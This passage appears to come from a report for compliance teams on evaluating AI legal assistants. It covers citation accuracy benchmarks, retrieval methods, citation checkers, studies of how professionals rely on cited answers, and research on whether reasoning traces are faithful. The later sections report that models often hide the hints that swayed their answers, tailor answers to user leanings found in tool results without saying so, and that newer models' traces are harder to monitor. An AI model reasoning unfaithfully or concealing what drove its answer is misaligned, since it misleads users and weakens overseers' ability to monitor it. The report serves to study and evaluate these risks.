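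The challenge as a whole covered 110 questions. Five specialist assistants competed against three general systems: GPT-5.5 with web search, GPT-5.5 with a basic search of the Act's text, and an unnamed model with built-in search. Under strict scoring, an answer counts only if it meets every criterion on the key, and a reference only if it also matches the paragraph or point, where the key gives one. Loose scoring gives credit for each criterion met and ignores paragraphs. These are the results, in per cent, for questions asked without any earlier conversation:

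| System | Answers, loose | Answers, strict | References, loose | References, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharos Labs | 95.4 | 89.1 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| Ansvar AI | 95.1 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5.5, basic search | 95.4 | 89.4 | 98.5 | 90.5 |
| GPT-5.5, web search | 94.4 | 89.1 | 99.1 | 89.7 |
| Antifragile AI | 89.7 | 81.2 | 92.4 | 70.8 |
| Unnamed search model | 83.8 | 70.9 | 83.0 | 53.6 |
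| Anonymous company | 88.7 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 67.7 |
| Anonymous university lab | 71.5 | 62.7 | 87.5 | 66.0 |

Only two of the five specialists, Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI, beat all three general systems on the overall score, which also reflects length, tone and speed. Their answers were no more accurate than those of GPT-5.5 with a basic search, but they were better at finding the right paragraph, and Pharos Labs also cited far fewer extra provisions. Several of the others often found the right article but missed the right paragraph, which is a serious error when that paragraph contains the exemption.

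Across individual responses, correct answers and correct references were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.18), so a firm that tests an assistant only on its conclusions will learn little about its sources. In *CTRAG*, for example, Roman, Rafferty and Devereux (2026) describe a compliance checker that they deployed at a Big Four professional services firm. They scored it only on its pass-or-fail verdicts, although the firm's analysts had also recorded the reasons for their own verdicts.

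The challenge has some weaknesses as evidence for buyers. Its organiser and only funder, regenold, is a regulatory consultancy. Of about 50 organisations and individuals invited, five took part, two of them anonymously. One person wrote the answer key and a second reviewed it. Some of the most frequent failures had more to do with hedged wording than with legal errors. An AI model marked the answers, though a human reviewer agreed with it on all 50 judgements sampled. An assistant also loses no marks for adding false statements to an otherwise complete answer.

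### Rules in several layers

Unlike the AI Act, which is a single document, many rulebooks have layers, in which a statute leaves the details to a decree and the decree leaves the amounts to a notice. *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, 2026) presents RegOps-Bench, a benchmark built from Korea's rules on government research funding, which have five tiers of authority, from statutes down to a practitioner's manual. Of the benchmark's 231 questions, 56 come from an official list of frequently asked questions, and a language model generated the other 175 from those 56.

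By the paper's strictest measure, a search succeeds only if every governing article is among the top ten results. The best method, the paper's own RefWalk, succeeded on 45.9 per cent of questions. The figure was 89.6 per cent for questions that one article can usually answer, and 10.5 per cent at the hardest level, where the answer depends on a condition and often on several documents. These hardest questions have about six governing articles on average. RefWalk found 43 per cent of those articles, but a partial set can easily omit the one containing the exception.

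RefWalk looks for the complete set as follows:

1. A language model reduces the question to a topic and four conditions: who is acting, when, how much is at stake and in what situation.
2. The program writes three queries, one with the original question, one with only the topic and conditions, and one with both.
3. It collects candidate articles with the combined query and adds articles one cross-reference away.
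4. A second model ranks all the candidates separately for each query.
5. Each article gets a score of 1/(60 + rank) for each query and keeps only its highest score.

The last step keeps each article's highest score, which favours an article that ranks near the top for one query and far down for the others. For example, if one article ranks 1st, 40th and 40th and another ranks 10th each time, their highest scores are 1/61 and 1/70, so the first article comes first. If the program added the scores, as is more common, the second would come first, by 0.043 to 0.036. Keeping the highest score raised the share of governing articles found from 36 to 44 per cent on questions at the second-hardest level, but made little difference at the other levels.

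The low figures may overstate the problem somewhat. Four practitioners reviewed 60 of the questions, and for a fifth of those questions, at least two reviewers agreed that the answer key included unnecessary articles. The language model also wrote most of the hardest questions, and its questions have longer answer keys than the official ones. Ju and Lee deliberately used small search models, so larger ones might find more.

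On 100 questions about US health-privacy rules (HIPAA), which have a flat structure, every one of the same methods found between 90 and 100 per cent of the governing rules. A vendor's success rate on flat rules is therefore weak evidence of how well its assistant will handle layered ones. EU investment law, with its directives, delegated acts and guidelines, looks more like the Korean case.

### Two ways of attaching citations

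How an assistant produces its citations affects which errors the officer will encounter. Many systems let the model write free text and add a list of sources at the end. RefWalk instead makes the model fill in a schema, which is a fixed form. Each entry begins with an article number, and the model can write claims only under an article.

One of Ju and Lee's examples is a research project with an overseas partner whose budget runs short. The entry for Article 28 of the spending standards contains two claims: changes to the spending plan need prior approval, and the requirement does not apply if the amount changed only because of the exchange rate. The entry for Article 73 contains the matching item from the list of approvals. A final field gives the answer in prose. The reader can check each entry separately, whereas a list of sources at the end does not show which source supports which sentence.

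Ju and Lee compared the two formats using the same retrieved passages. They measured citation precision, the share of cited articles that belong in the answer, and citation recall, the share of governing articles that the answer cites. With Qwen3.6-35B, the schema raised precision from 57.0 to 68.0 per cent but lowered recall from 56.3 to 53.6 per cent. With a smaller model, precision rose more, from 40.0 to 57.1 per cent, and recall fell more, from 51.1 to 46.5 per cent.

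They consider this a good trade-off because they think a false citation is far more dangerous than a missing one. That seems right for readers who will not open the links. For an officer who opens all of them, a missing citation may be more dangerous, because the officer can catch a wrong citation by reading the source but has nothing to open when the citation is missing.

The schema requires every claim to cite an article but does not ensure that the article is the right one, and nearly a third of the citations were still wrong. The final prose field, which a busy officer will read first, remains free text. The entries are also tied only to whole articles. When the correct paragraph or item had to match too, RefWalk's combined score for precision and recall fell from 54.9 to 38.1.

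Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, found a similar trade-off on four general datasets, though they divided the systems slightly differently. Systems that cited while writing were more precise but covered fewer claims and took longer. Systems that added or verified citations after drafting covered more claims, with competitive correctness. In both groups, citation quality depended mainly on the search, so a firm with a poor search tool should probably fix that before the format.

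### Automated citation checkers

Software can do part of the work on the first three questions. Liu and colleagues tested this by planting errors in excerpts from US appeal briefs and adding case summaries written by a model, many of them wrong. They then had AI agents with access to legal databases look for the errors. The table shows the percentage of errors that two of the agents found.

| Type of error | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
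|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100 | 94 |
| Name and reference belong to different cases | 100 | 84 |
| The quotation is not exact | 95 | 72 |
| The case does not support the statement | 83 | 66 |
| The page reference is wrong | 53 | 4 |

Claude Code had the highest F1 score, 68.8 per cent. Of the passages it flagged, 76 per cent contained an error, and it found 63 per cent of all errors. F1 is a kind of average of these two figures that stays low if either one is low. GPT-5 found 84 per cent of the errors, but most of its flags were false alarms. About a quarter of the citations in the dataset contained an error, so in a firm where errors are rarer, a larger share of the flags would be false.

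Both agents did worst on page references and next worst on misrepresented content, which is the error most likely to mislead an officer. Page references were difficult partly because free copies of court opinions often lack the official page numbers. A compliance team with its own rulebook in numbered paragraphs would not have this problem.

Having the right document helps a great deal. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave models the full text of a New York court decision and a single claim about it, and asked whether the decision supported the claim, contradicted it or did not address it. The best models were right in up to 97 per cent of 3,396 cases. They were worse at recognising missing support than contradictions, and sometimes marked unsupported claims as supported even though they had the whole decision.

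Verma tested for this weakness. He changed either the case or only the page in real citations, then gave 14 model configurations the text at the altered citation. They caught 93 to 100 per cent of the citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37 to 61 per cent in court opinions and 52 to 83 per cent in briefs, because they tended to accept a page that was merely on the same topic. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the valid citations in court opinions but missed nearly two-thirds of the wrong pages. GPT-4o caught 61 per cent of the wrong pages but wrongly flagged more than a third of the valid citations. Telling the models to verify support on the cited page helped them catch more errors but also led to more false alarms.

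These checkers date from mid-2026 or earlier, and newer models may well do better. Demir tried a cheaper method with models from October 2026. He accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a second model chose the same option. The second was a decision model, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 per cent of items, for about 1 per cent extra cost, but the share of items sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0 to 12.7 per cent. Whether that is worth it depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an extra lookup, and Demir knows of no empirical estimate of this for legal research.

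## How citations change a professional's decision

Automated checkers still miss some citations that do not support the answer, so the officer will sometimes see one and have to judge it. The closest evidence on how professionals handle this comes from medicine. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested physicians with an assistant that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then answers and cites the passages it used.

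### Forty-six physicians and a cited answer

The 46 physicians came from 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years of experience since finishing their specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which makes 736 decisions. Every question had three steps:

1. The physician answered alone.
2. The physician saw the assistant's answer and the text of each cited passage, then rated whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer.
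3. The physician kept or changed the original answer.

The team highlighted the relevant sentences and hid the names of the sources. It did not tell the physicians that some of the assistant's answers were wrong, and it gave them no feedback as they worked.

Accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent to 82.6 per cent. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Together they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. On average, they accepted good advice about as often as they resisted bad advice (RAIR 64.3 per cent, RSR 64.6 per cent).

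The averages hide a large difference, which appears once the cases are split by whether the physician thought that at least one passage supported the assistant's answer:

| Case | What the physician did | At least one passage seemed to support the assistant | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, assistant right | Switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
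| Physician right, assistant wrong | Kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer for it in 15 of 23 cases. They almost never did so when they saw no support for the wrong answer.

Physicians were reasonable to treat a passage that looked supportive as evidence that the assistant was right. The assistant was right in 121 of the 144 cases in the middle column, so a physician who always switched in those cases would have gained far more than they lost. But this evidence did not help when the assistant was wrong and the passage still looked supportive, and those are the cases where a firm wants a human reviewer.

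### What the design cannot show

Physicians in this study rated for themselves whether a passage supported the assistant's answer, after seeing that answer. Those whom the answer had already persuaded may have read the passage more generously, so their persuasion may have influenced the rating. Physicians also agreed only poorly to moderately about individual passages. To separate cause from effect, Chanda and colleagues suggest pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely match the topic.

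The study had no group that saw the assistant's answers without citations, and none that just took a second look at the questions or consulted a textbook, so it can't show how much of the 11.8-point gain came from the citations.

The finding about wrong advice is based on 23 cases with apparent support and 25 without. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 17 to 53 per cent with apparent support and 79 to 100 per cent without it. The intervals are far enough apart that the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

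The questions also favoured the assistant. The team drew them from the 45.5 per cent of a larger set for which the search tool rated the material it found as sufficient. Each question had one best answer among a few options, unlike a question that asks for a list of duties.

A repealed provision can fully support an answer that is now wrong, as in the earlier example of the AI Act's old deadline. A compliance officer could read the provision correctly and still be misled. Chanda and colleagues' argument that any apparent support for a wrong answer must be an illusion therefore carries over poorly to compliance.

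### The physicians scored below the assistant

The published counts also make it possible to calculate how the assistant would have done alone on the same 736 decisions:

- The physicians were right at first in 521 cases. The assistant was wrong in 48 of these, so both were right in 473.
- The physicians were wrong at first in 215 cases, and the assistant was right in 171 of these.
- The assistant was therefore right in 473 + 171 = 644 of 736 cases, or 87.5 per cent.

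Separate figures in the paper also give an overall accuracy of 87.5 per cent. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions and found, by majority vote, that 154 had a supporting citation. The assistant correctly answered 92.9 per cent of those 154 and 65.8 per cent of the other 38, for a total of 168 correct answers.

The physicians finished with 608 right answers, or 82.6 per cent, about five percentage points below the assistant. Chanda and colleagues note that the assisted physicians did not exceed the assistant's accuracy. This result fails the stricter test of appropriate reliance that Schemmer and colleagues propose, which requires the person and the AI together to outperform either one alone.

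The physicians could have done much better. Had they accepted every correction and kept every right answer, they would have scored 692, or 94.0 per cent. They fell 84 short:

| Reason for the shortfall | Cases |
|---|---|
| Stayed wrong although the assistant was right | 61 |
| Gave up a right answer when the assistant was wrong | 17 |
| Gave up a right answer that the assistant shared | 6 |

The last row is odd, and may reflect careless mistakes or passages that confused people. The physicians lost more right answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. Whether rejecting good advice also does more harm depends on the consequences of each kind of error, and so does whether to let the assistant act alone.

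### When sources help people resist wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared answers with and without sources, although they tested members of the public. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly.

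With each question, participants saw a prewritten answer from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three clickable links, both, or neither. Each participant saw every combination once, and the table shows how often they went along with Theta.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
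|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources alone made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, whereas explanations alone made them agree more with both. (When answers came with neither, people agreed more with the wrong ones, probably because the researchers had picked questions whose true answers sound unlikely.) In their review, Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources and explanations differ in effect because sources make an answer easier to check, while explanations may only make it feel complete.

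A firm may still have reason to keep the explanations. Participants were right slightly more often with sources alone than with sources and explanations (52.6 against 51.5 per cent on average), but half of the answers they saw were wrong. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right nine times in ten, they would be right about 74 per cent of the time with both and 69 per cent with sources alone. With both, they would also accept more of the assistant's errors, so the choice again depends on how much harm an accepted error does.

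Explanations did help in one situation, when they contradicted themselves, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. One gave Brazil 213 million of the continent's 430 million people but still concluded that this was more than two-thirds. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3 per cent when it was consistent.

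Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong and had supplied links, people who opened at least one were right only 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who opened none. Part of this gap may exist because more careful people click more.

The links in this experiment were unusually good. All led to real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate, so a person who opened one below a wrong answer had a fair chance of finding something that contradicted it. The physicians, by contrast, sometimes found a passage that seemed to agree with the wrong answer. Real assistants don't always provide good links. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), an audit of models with web search, found that 30.6 per cent of citations distorted their sources.

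### Citations that nobody opens

A citation can affect people who never read it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave participants a chatbot's answers with no citations, one or five. Some citations were relevant and others were random. Citations raised trust even when they were random, but participants who checked them trusted the answers less. Some participants in the Theta experiment likewise wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers for lacking them.

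Outside experiments, people rarely open the sources that AI answers cite. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that 1 per cent of visits to pages with an AI summary led to a click on a source cited in it. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a user study of several chatbots, found the highest click rate with ChatGPT, at about 12 per cent of occasions, yet participants mostly reported high satisfaction. Compliance officers have stronger reasons to check sources than people searching the web, but a firm should not assume that its officers usually do so unless it has measured how often they open them.

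People seem more likely to open source text when it is placed where they are already looking. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 lay participants judged an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which the system got wrong. For each claim, participants could reveal two evidence documents on the same screen with one click each. Sixty-four per cent opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

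These participants used the system's verdict 73.4 per cent of the time when it was right and 35.7 per cent when it was wrong. Their alternative was to ask for more research, which is easier than committing to the opposite answer, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Theta's. Everyone had access to the documents, so the results don't show how much the documents contributed.

Written explanations again led participants to check less. Among participants who saw only the verdict and a certainty figure, 83 per cent opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups that also got an explanation. Those two groups did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts. The explanations quoted or summarised the evidence, which may have made mistakes easier to see. Participants who trusted the system more reported using the evidence less.

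### Less trust without more editing

An interface can also do some of the comparing for the reader. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built one that splits an answer into separate claims and matches each with claims and evidence from the source papers. It flags evidence in the answer that has no close match in the papers and lists relevant claims that the answer left out.

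The team tested PaperTrail with 26 researchers and research engineers at NASA. Each edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration, using PaperTrail for one and an ordinary citation display for the other. The ordinary display was already better than a bare link, because clicking a sentence brought up the exact source text.

The researchers trusted the model less with PaperTrail, giving it an average of 3.68 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.22 with the ordinary display. The gap was a little under half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.44). But they did not edit the draft significantly more with PaperTrail. Reliance, which is 1 if someone leaves the draft untouched and falls as they rewrite it, was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without.

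The participants may have had doubts but no time to act on them. The team asked them to aim for about twenty minutes per task, and the system took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half mentioned time pressure, and one said it led them to depend on the AI more and check less. Participants also found PaperTrail less usable, and one complained of clutter on a small laptop screen.

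The measure could also have missed a benefit, because someone who checks a good draft and finds nothing wrong will leave it alone, and someone who fixes one dangerous sentence barely changes the score. Nobody graded the finished texts, so the study can't show whether participants removed more errors. With 26 people, it could also have missed a modest change in editing. The drop in trust shows that detailed provenance can make experts warier, but a firm would still need to know whether they catch more mistakes.

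### Reading a passage critically

The mixed results make sense if a citation's effect depends on what the reader does with it. A citation helps when the reader opens it and notices that it conflicts with the answer. If nobody opens it, it mainly makes the answer seem more credible. But opening a citation is not enough, since the physicians had every passage in front of them and had to rate each one, yet still changed right answers to wrong ones.

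Suppose the officer believes that an exemption frees the firm from one of the duties on the assistant's list. The assistant cites the general rule, and the passage does establish the duty. But it contains nothing about the exemption, which may be two articles further on, so it is equally consistent with both views. The officer could still easily conclude from the citation that the assistant was right and the exemption was a false memory.

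It therefore helps to check whether the passage rules out the officer's own answer, as well as whether it agrees with the assistant's. If it doesn't rule out the officer's answer, the officer still has to look up the exemption. This takes a little discipline, because a passage on the right subject feels like an answer.

### What to put on the screen

Several ways of displaying sources follow from this evidence, but researchers have tested them to very different degrees.

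| Display | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| Sources without an explanation | Kim and colleagues compared this with three alternatives. Lay people accepted fewer wrong answers. |
| The source text on the same screen | Most lay participants opened it in the study by Warren and colleagues, who did not compare it with external links. |
| Claims matched to evidence, with flags for weak support and omissions | Martin-Boyle and colleagues found lower trust among experts and no significant change in editing. |
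| A required rating of each passage | Every physician did this in the study by Chanda and colleagues, so its effect is unknown. |
| A warning that the search found little | Chanda and colleagues propose it but did not test it. |
| A label for passages that match the topic without proving the answer | Chanda and colleagues propose this too, also without a test. |
| Sources placed above the explanation | Kim and colleagues suggest it but did not test it. |

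The case for showing the exact passage beside each statement is fairly strong. Readers don't have to follow a link, and *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) cites some earlier evidence that people assess answers faster with retrieved passages than by searching a full text. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a related experiment on chatbots that analyse data, in which online participants could open the analytic steps behind a claim in a floating window. Compared with people who saw no explanation, they tended to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate. Participants rated single claims and did not make decisions with consequences.

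Marking unsupported claims is also sensible, provided that officers don't assume that unmarked claims are supported and skip checking them. PaperTrail can miss unsupported claims because it flags them by text similarity, with a lenient threshold to avoid too many alerts. Its list of omissions is also incomplete, because the step that extracts claims recovered only 62 per cent of the reference claims in one test collection and 88 per cent in another.

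The physicians' results should make firms cautious about requiring officers to tick a box confirming that a passage supports the answer. Chanda and colleagues recommend testing an explicit check that comes before anyone revises an answer, but their participants already had to rate every passage before revising. A box where officers write what the passage leaves unanswered might work better, though none of these studies tested one.

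Both the physician study and the one by Warren and colleagues hid where the passages came from. Some lay participants then guessed at a source's reliability from the style of the passage, giving more credit to passages with statistics. A compliance officer needs the actual source details to judge a passage's legal status and date. Seeing a regulator's name beside a passage could also make the officer less critical of the assistant's claims about what the passage proves, but neither study could measure this effect.

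## Reading the assistant's reasoning

Besides the links, the officer's screen shows a short summary of the model's reasoning. Suppose that, according to the summary, an exemption covers only professional clients, so a disclosure duty applies to the new fund. The officer could treat the summary as an account of how the assistant reached its answer, and perhaps file it, or use it to look for mistakes.

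A faithful account of how a model reached its answer might be too long or too strange for anyone to find an error in it, while an argument the model made up afterwards could still lead a compliance officer to the right exemption. Researchers have mostly tested whether explanations are faithful separately from whether they help people check the answer.

### The hint test

Nobody can read a language model's computation as a list of reasons, so researchers usually test faithfulness indirectly. They add a cue that changes the model's answer, then check whether the trace mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test like this:

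1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and the program stores the answer and the trace.
2. The program asks the question again with a hint that points to a wrong option. One hint states that a Stanford professor believes this option is correct. Another claims that the model itself chose it in an earlier conversation.
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint counts as having influenced the answer. The program sets all other cases aside.
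4. A classifier, which can be a word search or another language model, decides whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose traces acknowledge the hint.

The same thing could happen to the officer. Suppose the officer adds "I think the exemption applies here" to a question, and this changes the assistant's answer. If the trace contains only arguments based on the wording of the exemption, it leaves out the remark that changed the answer.

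Young traces this kind of test to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that biased cues in a prompt could change a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six types of hint. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

The test covers only the cue that the researchers planted, so a trace that mentions the professor may still omit something else that affected the answer.

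### Newer models and an unstable measure

In early 2026, Young tested 12 open-weight models, whose raw traces are visible because anyone can download the models. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful.

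These figures depend heavily on the classifier. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three classifiers to the same traces. The first, a word search, rated 74.4 per cent of them faithful. The second added a panel of three language models to judge the traces where the search had found nothing, which raised the figure to 82.6 per cent. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer and rated 69.7 per cent faithful. The table compares the last two classifiers by type of hint.

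| Hint | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor favours this option | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose this option before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Data attached to the question give this option as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key gives this option | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Word searches and stricter judges differ most on traces that involve the professor's opinion. A trace might mention that opinion in its first line, argue on other grounds and end at the professor's option. A word search will find "professor" and count the trace as faithful, but a stricter judge may decide that the stated reasoning did not depend on the professor at all. The officer needs the stricter standard to learn what the conclusion rests on.

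The choice of classifier also changes which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 with the search and panel, but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8 and 74.8 per cent, compared with 39 per cent in Anthropic's study, though Young's hints were also more explicit and the model may have changed between the studies. A vendor's claim that its traces are 90 per cent faithful therefore means little unless the vendor explains how it measured this. Still, at least one trace in six omitted the hint under all three classifiers.

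The hints that resemble ordinary office conversation did worst under the strict judge. An officer who wants an independent answer should probably leave their own view out of the question. If they have already mentioned it, they can start a new conversation and ask again in neutral terms. If the answer changes, that is a warning sign regardless of what the reasoning trace contains.

### Cues in retrieved documents

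Compliance assistants also read text that the user did not write. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether it matters where a cue comes from. They asked 15 open-weight models about matters of opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, and included evidence of the user's leanings. The evidence appeared, with the same wording, either in the user's message or in a tool result, as it would if the assistant had searched a mailbox.

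The team counted how often an answer followed the user's leaning when the reasoning trace contained no decision to do so. In all 15 models, this happened more often with tool results, by 3 to 21 percentage points. It was also generally more common when the model had to infer the leaning from raw emails or notes than when it received a plain summary of them.

Instructing the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap between the two channels in seven models and widened it in four. In four of those seven models, the gap narrowed mainly because they left out more when the cue was in the user's message.

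These were political and personal preferences, so the percentages do not apply to questions about a rulebook. A retrieved provision is also supposed to influence the answer. The risk is greater with an assistant that can search email, where it might find a message from a product manager who hopes for a light reading of the rules. The officer would want to know if that message affected the advice, and the trace may not show this.

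### What an unfaithful trace can still reveal

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in August 2025 that a trace can be informative even if it is unfaithful. Young's third paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), supports this with a comparison of the raw traces and final answers in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint:

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
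|---|---|
| In the trace and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the trace | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases, someone who read only the answer would have missed a clue in the trace. The true share may be lower, because the word lists included common terms such as "source" and "consistent", which a long trace could easily contain for other reasons.

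Gema and colleagues measured how much the reasoning trace adds for a reader who already has the answer. They had GPT-5.6 Luna read transcripts and rate how strongly each answer was tailored to the user's leaning. With the answer and the trace, it rated a tailored transcript higher than an untailored one about 72 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The trace contributed at most two percentage points, and nothing detectable when the cue about the user's leaning came from a tool. A weaker model gained two to three points from the trace in every condition. METR's argument seems right, but the trace added little information in this setting.

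The officer also sees less than these researchers did, since the major providers seem to show only a summary of the trace. A summary may leave out the sentence that mentions the product manager's email, and the officer cannot compare it with the original. The hint tests above used raw traces, so they did not measure how faithful the summaries are.

The raw traces may also be getting less useful. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's trace harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Results from the open-weight models of early 2026 could therefore make today's leading models look more transparent than they are.

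A firm can file a reasoning summary as text that the assistant displayed, with a label explaining that it may not reflect what determined the answer. The firm should not file it as the record of why the assistant gave that answer.

Some researchers examine the activity inside the model instead of the text. Mannix (2026), in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, describes a research system that flags when an agent is about to do something risky. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), an earlier paper from Barclays, applied similar methods to credit-risk analysis, bias and hallucination. Anthropic uses such tools in its monitoring, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They also require access to the model's internals, which firms normally lack when they use an assistant through a provider's website.

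### Do readers catch more errors?

An explanation may help a reader even if it does not accurately describe how the model works. Palod and colleagues compared five displays in the experiment mentioned earlier for its results on one-sided justifications. The participants were high-school graduates who knew enough to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problems. Each participant judged whether eight answers, four of them wrong, were correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

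Each group of 25 people saw the answers in one of these forms:

- the answer alone
- the answer with the model's raw trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace, which another model had written in under 250 words
- the answer with a one-sided justification, which another model had written after being told to explain why the answer was correct
- the answer with arguments for and against it, also written afterwards

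| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 46.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 49.0% | 43.6% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 42.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 40.9% |

The trace made people more willing to accept right answers but hardly affected how many wrong ones they caught. A second, slightly different set of figures in the paper leads to the same conclusion. Half the answers were wrong, so overall accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers caught. The share caught is therefore twice the accuracy minus the share accepted, which gives 2 × 53.8 − 60.9 = 46.7 per cent for the answer alone and 2 × 60.4 − 76.0 = 44.8 per cent for the trace. The two sets of figures differ on which display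 helped people catch more wrong answers, but the difference is tiny in both.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a person judged correct. It was highest for people who saw no explanation. This weakens the abstract's claim that traces and post-hoc explanations are persuasive but not informative. People who saw a trace accepted more answers, but most of the additional ones were right. The claim best fits the one-sided justification, because it led people to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

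The statistical tests support only part of the ranking. The team compared people who saw arguments for and against the answer with people who saw each of the other displays. Those who saw only the answer had 28 per cent lower odds of judging it correctly (p = 0.032). Those who saw the one-sided justification had 73 per cent higher odds of accepting a wrong answer (p = 0.017). The other ten comparisons of people's judgements were not significant, including whether arguments for and against help people catch more wrong answers than no explanation does. With twelve tests, one result of this size could easily occur by chance.

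Participants' opinions were a poor guide to which display worked. They rated 83 per cent of the one-sided justifications as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57 per cent of the raw traces. Yet the justifications came from a different model that had been instructed which answer to defend. A firm that chooses its display by surveying users could pick the one with which they catch the fewest errors.

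### A study in which explanations helped

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a large benefit from explanations. The researchers gave 80 university students with backgrounds in science or engineering ten logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. The students, in four groups of 20, saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were correct. Each group saw the answers with a different type of support. Three of the groups are relevant here, and the fourth saw probabilities.

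| Support | Overall accuracy | Agreed when the model was right | Found the right answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer alone | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With the model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Only the students who saw the model's explanations scored higher than the model's own 60 per cent. They accepted more good advice and corrected more bad advice than the other groups did, and appropriate reliance requires both. Even so, they left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

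The gain in overall accuracy is too large to attribute to chance. The evidence on recovery from errors is weaker because it comes from the same four questions for every student. The paper also gives identical test statistics for recovery and overall accuracy, so one of them is probably a copying mistake. No group worked without AI, so the study cannot show whether the model's answers alone helped or hindered the students.

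### Why the results differ

The most plausible reason is that the students could check the steps themselves. An LSAT question contains a short argument and everything needed to answer it. A student who reads that option B confuses a cause with an effect can look at option B and check. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose participants who could not check the answers and so had to rely largely on how convincing the text seemed.

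Palod and colleagues' results allow a rough test of this idea, because participants rated their own ability to solve each problem. The table shows how many percentage points each display added to accuracy compared with the answer alone.

| Display | Might solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | +14.3 | +12.2 |
| Summary of the trace | +4.4 | +10.3 |
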